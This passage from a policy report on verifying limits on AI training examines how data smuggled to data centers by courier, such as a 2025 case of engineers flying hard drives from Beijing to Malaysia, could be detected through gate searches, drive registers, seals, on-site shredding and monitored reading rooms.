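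### The flights from Beijing to Malaysia

The best-documented case of AI developers avoiding the network comes from a Wall Street Journal article of June 2025, republished in full by Mint as *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the article doesn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. US export controls prevented it from buying such chips in China.

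The company's engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be hard once the data was abroad. They loaded the data onto the servers in Malaysia and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

The company had already used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, when Nvidia and its vendors were auditing customers more strictly, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian company instead. The account relies on unnamed people involved in the trips, so outsiders can't check most of it.

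News outlets disagree about how much data the engineers carried. The Journal wrote that "the drives contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means all 60 drives together, or about 1.3 TB each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 PB by counting 80 TB for each drive, and TechRadar repeated that figure. No hard drive of the time could hold 80 TB. In January 2025, Seagate was sending selected customers samples of a new model that held up to 36 TB (Seagate, 2025), and 60 of those would hold 2.2 PB.

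The Journal described hard drives. Solidigm (2024) had announced a larger SSD, of 122 TB, and ServeTheHome reported that it would be available in the first quarter of 2025, but it is very unlikely that the engineers' company had 60 of these brand-new drives in early March. A few days after the first article, Shilov wrote for Tom's Hardware, in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*, that each engineer had carried "tens of terabytes", which fits 80 TB in total but not 4.8 PB.

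The engineers thought that sending the data over the internet could take months. It would on a slow connection, since 80 TB takes 74 days at 100 Mb/s but about a week at 1 Gb/s. Tom's Hardware added that the engineers wanted to avoid attention online, but the Journal mentioned only speed.

Shilov calculated that the 300 servers held at most 2,400 GPUs and did not consider this a powerful cluster. But at the speed assumed for the example site's GPUs, 2,400 of them could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Meters on the data center's cables would not have recorded the data the engineers brought in by suitcase, or the trained model if they carried it out the same way.

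### Malaysia's response

On June 18, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. The ministry explained that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act, Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips* reported. It also promised to help other governments monitor trade in goods subject to their own export controls, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing requires Chinese firms to follow local laws.

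The trade ministry doesn't appear to have published any finding about the hard drives. Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) reported a July statement by the trade minister, but that statement was about chips leaving the country. That month Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. Importing them still requires no permit, as CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* noted in November 2026.

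Malaysian rules also don't require data centers to disclose who uses their computers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The government is considering a law that would let it monitor data centers. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) lists the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs among the information the government wants from companies planning new sites.

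The United States has meanwhile moved to restrict the rental of computing power. A rule issued in mid-November 2026 requires a license to supply chips to data centers that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's own unit, which works out to about 760 H100s. If the 2,400 GPUs in Malaysia were H100s, they would be about three times the threshold. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that the rule took effect at once, but WilmerHale wrote on November 18 that it would take effect only when published in the Federal Register, which had not yet happened.

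These measures cover chips and customers but not storage media. That priority makes sense for export controls, because the 80 TB would have been of little use without the chips. A verifier at a declared site has a different problem, because the chips are already there legally.

### Which transfers a courier can replace

Couriers can carry a lot of data but take hours or days to arrive. One 245 TB drive on a 12-hour journey moves data at an average of 45 Gb/s, yet the other site receives nothing until the drive arrives. The delay hardly matters for a single delivery, but it adds up when the sites have to wait for each other repeatedly.

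| Transfer | Journeys each way | Delay if each journey takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 TB text corpus | 1 | Half a day |
| A 1 TB model | 1 | Half a day |
| Low-communication training, exchanging every 500 steps | 250 | 125 days |
| Standard training, exchanging at every step | 125,000 | 171 years |

The last two rows use the earlier example of a model with 91 billion weights, which two sites with 1,000 GPUs each could train in about two weeks. Couriers would therefore make the low-communication run about ten times longer and the standard run impossible. If the sites were an hour's drive apart, the 250 journeys would add about ten days, but guards should notice the pattern of daily traffic through the gates.

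Two sites could also exchange updates less often. With one exchange a day and 10 seconds per step, each would train alone for 8,640 steps between exchanges. Rahman's formula gives an efficiency loss of about 20 percent, but that estimate deserves little weight because the DiLoCo tests described earlier used at most 500 steps. Training in turns is more realistic because it requires only one delivery of a 1.2 TB checkpoint. The verifier therefore needs gate inspections mainly to catch datasets and checkpoints, and can rely on the meters to detect frequent synchronization.

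### Portal monitoring at missile factories

Arms control inspectors have watched factory gates for years at a time. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia had made one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. American inspectors therefore lived at Votkinsk all year and checked what left the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the banned Pershing II. Each side could station up to 30 people.

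The inspectors checked only vehicles large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage, which they identified with scales and measuring equipment. They could also look inside eight missile canisters a year, chosen at random. At Votkinsk the Americans added CargoScan, an X-ray machine for railcars. In March 1990, several missiles left the plant without a scan during a dispute over how to use the machine.

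The START I treaty of 1991 continued the monitoring at Votkinsk and extended it to other missile plants. The monitoring ended after 21 years, when the treaty expired in December 2009. The next treaty, New START, had no resident inspectors at factory gates, and the parties instead notified each other before a new missile left the plant. Rival states have therefore accepted permanent gate inspections, but they chose not to keep them once the treaty expired.

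An SS-20 was more than 16 meters long and had about 400,000 times the volume of Micron's SSD. The treaty's rule was practical because missiles that large let inspectors ignore every person and nearly every car. At a data center, any toolbox or lunch bag is large enough to hold a drive. Portal monitoring in its original form would help with other parts of an agreement by catching an operator moving racks of chips out of the building, but it would not catch storage media.

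Treaty inspectors could also draw conclusions more easily, because a banned missile at the gate was a violation whatever its owner planned to do with it. A drive at the gate may be a spare part, a customer's backup or a forbidden dataset, and it looks the same in each case. Treaty inspectors mainly watched the exit, while a verifier at a data center has to watch for both datasets coming in and models going out.

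### Searching people and deliveries

To stop people from carrying drives in or out, a verifier has to search people as well as vehicles. The clearest rule is that nobody may bring in any storage. Staff would leave phones, watches and laptops in lockers, as they do at many classified facilities, and technicians would use laptops that stay inside. Any device found at the gate would then break the rule, so inspectors could identify a breach without reading the device's contents.

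Searching everyone who enters or leaves seems manageable. If 500 people enter and leave the example site each day and an airport-style lane handles 150 people an hour, the 1,000 searches would take a little under seven hours of lane time, although shift changes would require several lanes. The operator can't staff the lanes alone, because the guards would be searching for something their own employer might have sent. The obvious solution would be joint teams from the operator and the verifier. The operator will also want to search the verifier's inspectors, because they could carry out a model as easily as anyone else.

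Searches work much better against bulky or repeated transfers than against small ones. X-ray operators would easily see 15 hard drives in a suitcase but might miss a memory card that weighs less than a gram. If each search finds a small device half the time, a plan that requires ten trips has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unnoticed, while a plan that requires one trip has an even chance. Searches therefore protect least against the export of a finished model's checkpoint, which takes only one trip and is also the hardest transfer to find with a meter.

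Even so, a 50 percent chance of getting caught may deter an operator who could lose a license. A successful search also produces physical evidence and a person to question. An employee who had no part in making the plan could report it or refuse to take the risk.

### What routine hardware replacement adds

Guards can turn away a visitor's drive, but the site needs new drives to keep running. An eight-GPU server typically has about ten SSDs, so the example site's 25,000 servers contain about 250,000. Storing a year of outgoing traffic for the hash checks would take another 55,000 hard drives of 44 TB. The storage company Backblaze has reported that roughly 1.5 percent of its hard drives fail each year. If that rate holds for all 305,000 drives, the site would need to replace about 4,600 a year, or a dozen a day, whereas a missile factory might ship a few dozen missiles in a busy year.

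Inspectors could allow drives to enter the site but never leave it. A failed drive may still contain readable data, so the operator would destroy it on site while the verifier watches. Large cloud companies already destroy old drives on site to protect their customers. The shredder has to cut finely because the memory chips in an SSD are small enough to survive coarse shredding. For SSDs with classified data, the US National Security Agency requires pieces no larger than 2 millimeters.

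The operator would lose the right to return failed drives under warranty. At the price used in the earlier estimate for the traffic archive, a 44 TB hard drive costs about €770. Replacing 4,600 drives a year would cost €3.5 million annually, which is very little for a site that cost billions. Servers sent back to the manufacturer for repair would have to leave without their drives.

New drives also need a check, because a drive in the manufacturer's packaging may already hold data. The verifier could fill each drive with random numbers and then read them back. If a drive returns 44 TB of random numbers without an error, it has no room for anything else, provided that 44 TB is its true capacity. Inspectors could check the capacity by taking apart a few drives from each delivery. Writing and reading take 44 hours each, so if a dozen new drives arrived each day, about 45 would be under test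 at any time, and a few shelves of equipment would be enough to test them.

Operators can also replace drives less often. Microsoft once sealed 864 servers in a steel container, left it on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, perhaps partly because nobody was there to bump into them. An AI data center can't go two years without a technician, but it could leave failed drives in place and replace about 380 of them once a month, with inspectors present. That would be easier to supervise than a dozen replacements every day.

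### Registers and seals

Each drive has a serial number, so the operator could keep a register of every drive and its location. The verifier would update it whenever a drive arrived or was shredded. Inspectors could then compare the register with the drives in the racks.

Random checks of the register are unlikely to detect a few missing drives. If five drives have disappeared and inspectors check 3,000 of the 305,000, they have about a 5 percent chance of checking a place where one should be. Servers can automatically report the serial numbers of all their drives, which covers the whole site, but the operator controls the software that sends the reports. A register also can't show that someone copied a model onto an unlisted device. It is useful mainly because it makes any unlisted drive inside the site a violation, whatever the drive's purpose.

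Seals can help detect when a visitor connects a device to a machine. The operator could block unused ports and lock the racks, and the verifier could seal both and point cameras at the aisles. Seals work best on equipment that nobody needs to open. Another advantage of monthly replacement is that the verifier would break fewer seals. A verifier who has to break and replace a dozen every day will have trouble telling routine work from tampering.

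### Reading drives outside the boundary

Some permitted transfers will still arrive on drives, such as a customer's archive or a backup after a disaster. The operator could receive these in a reading room outside the boundary:

1. The operator declares the delivery, with the number of drives, the amount of data and its purpose.
2. The courier brings the drives to the reading room and never enters the data center.
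3. A computer there copies the files to the site over a declared link, past the usual tap.
4. The courier takes the drives away again, or the operator destroys them.

The delivery then becomes an ordinary upload, which the verifier can check like any other. Amazon's terminals for customers' drives already work in a similar way, although Amazon built them for convenience, not verification. With 23 hard drives running at once, the reading room would send about 52 Gb/s and finish a petabyte in 44 hours. If the site has a tight bandwidth cap, the room would need its own fast link, such as the inward-only one suggested for permitted models.

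Exports could work the same way in reverse, with an empty drive filled in the reading room after the model has crossed the tap. The procedure doesn't help with encrypted files that the operator can't open. It also depends on the searches, since an operator with something to hide wouldn't use the room.

If the agreement had covered the data center in Malaysia, the engineers could have handed over their 60 drives at such a room. The 80 TB is 160 times the 0.5 TB threshold suggested earlier for declaring uploads, so the operator would have had to explain what the data was for.

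### Storage already inside

Gate inspections don't cover drives that were already in the building when the inspections began. At a site that only serves a chatbot, erasing those drives would be simpler than searching them for a hidden corpus. The verifier could run the random-number test on each server's SSDs. The operator would then reload the declared model and software through the staging server that checks files against the registry.

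The operator could do this one block of 256 GPUs at a time. A typical 3.84 TB server drive takes about 20 minutes to fill at 3 GB/s. If each block is out of service for six hours, including the reinstallation, the operator loses about $25,000 in revenue per block at Cankaya's estimate, or about $20 million across the whole site. That loss is substantial, but the operator would incur it only once.

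Erasing customers' files isn't an option. If a site stores 500 PB for its customers and 60 TB of that is a hidden text corpus, the sealed computers would have to open about 25,000 random samples for a 95 percent chance of finding some of it. They could open that many, but some customers would object, and files that only the customer can decrypt would remain unexplained.

Rented servers are easier to check in one respect, because data centers normally erase them between tenants and the verifier could test the drives at each handover. For 300 servers like those in Malaysia, that would mean testing about 3,000 drives, all of them empty if the data center has erased them properly.
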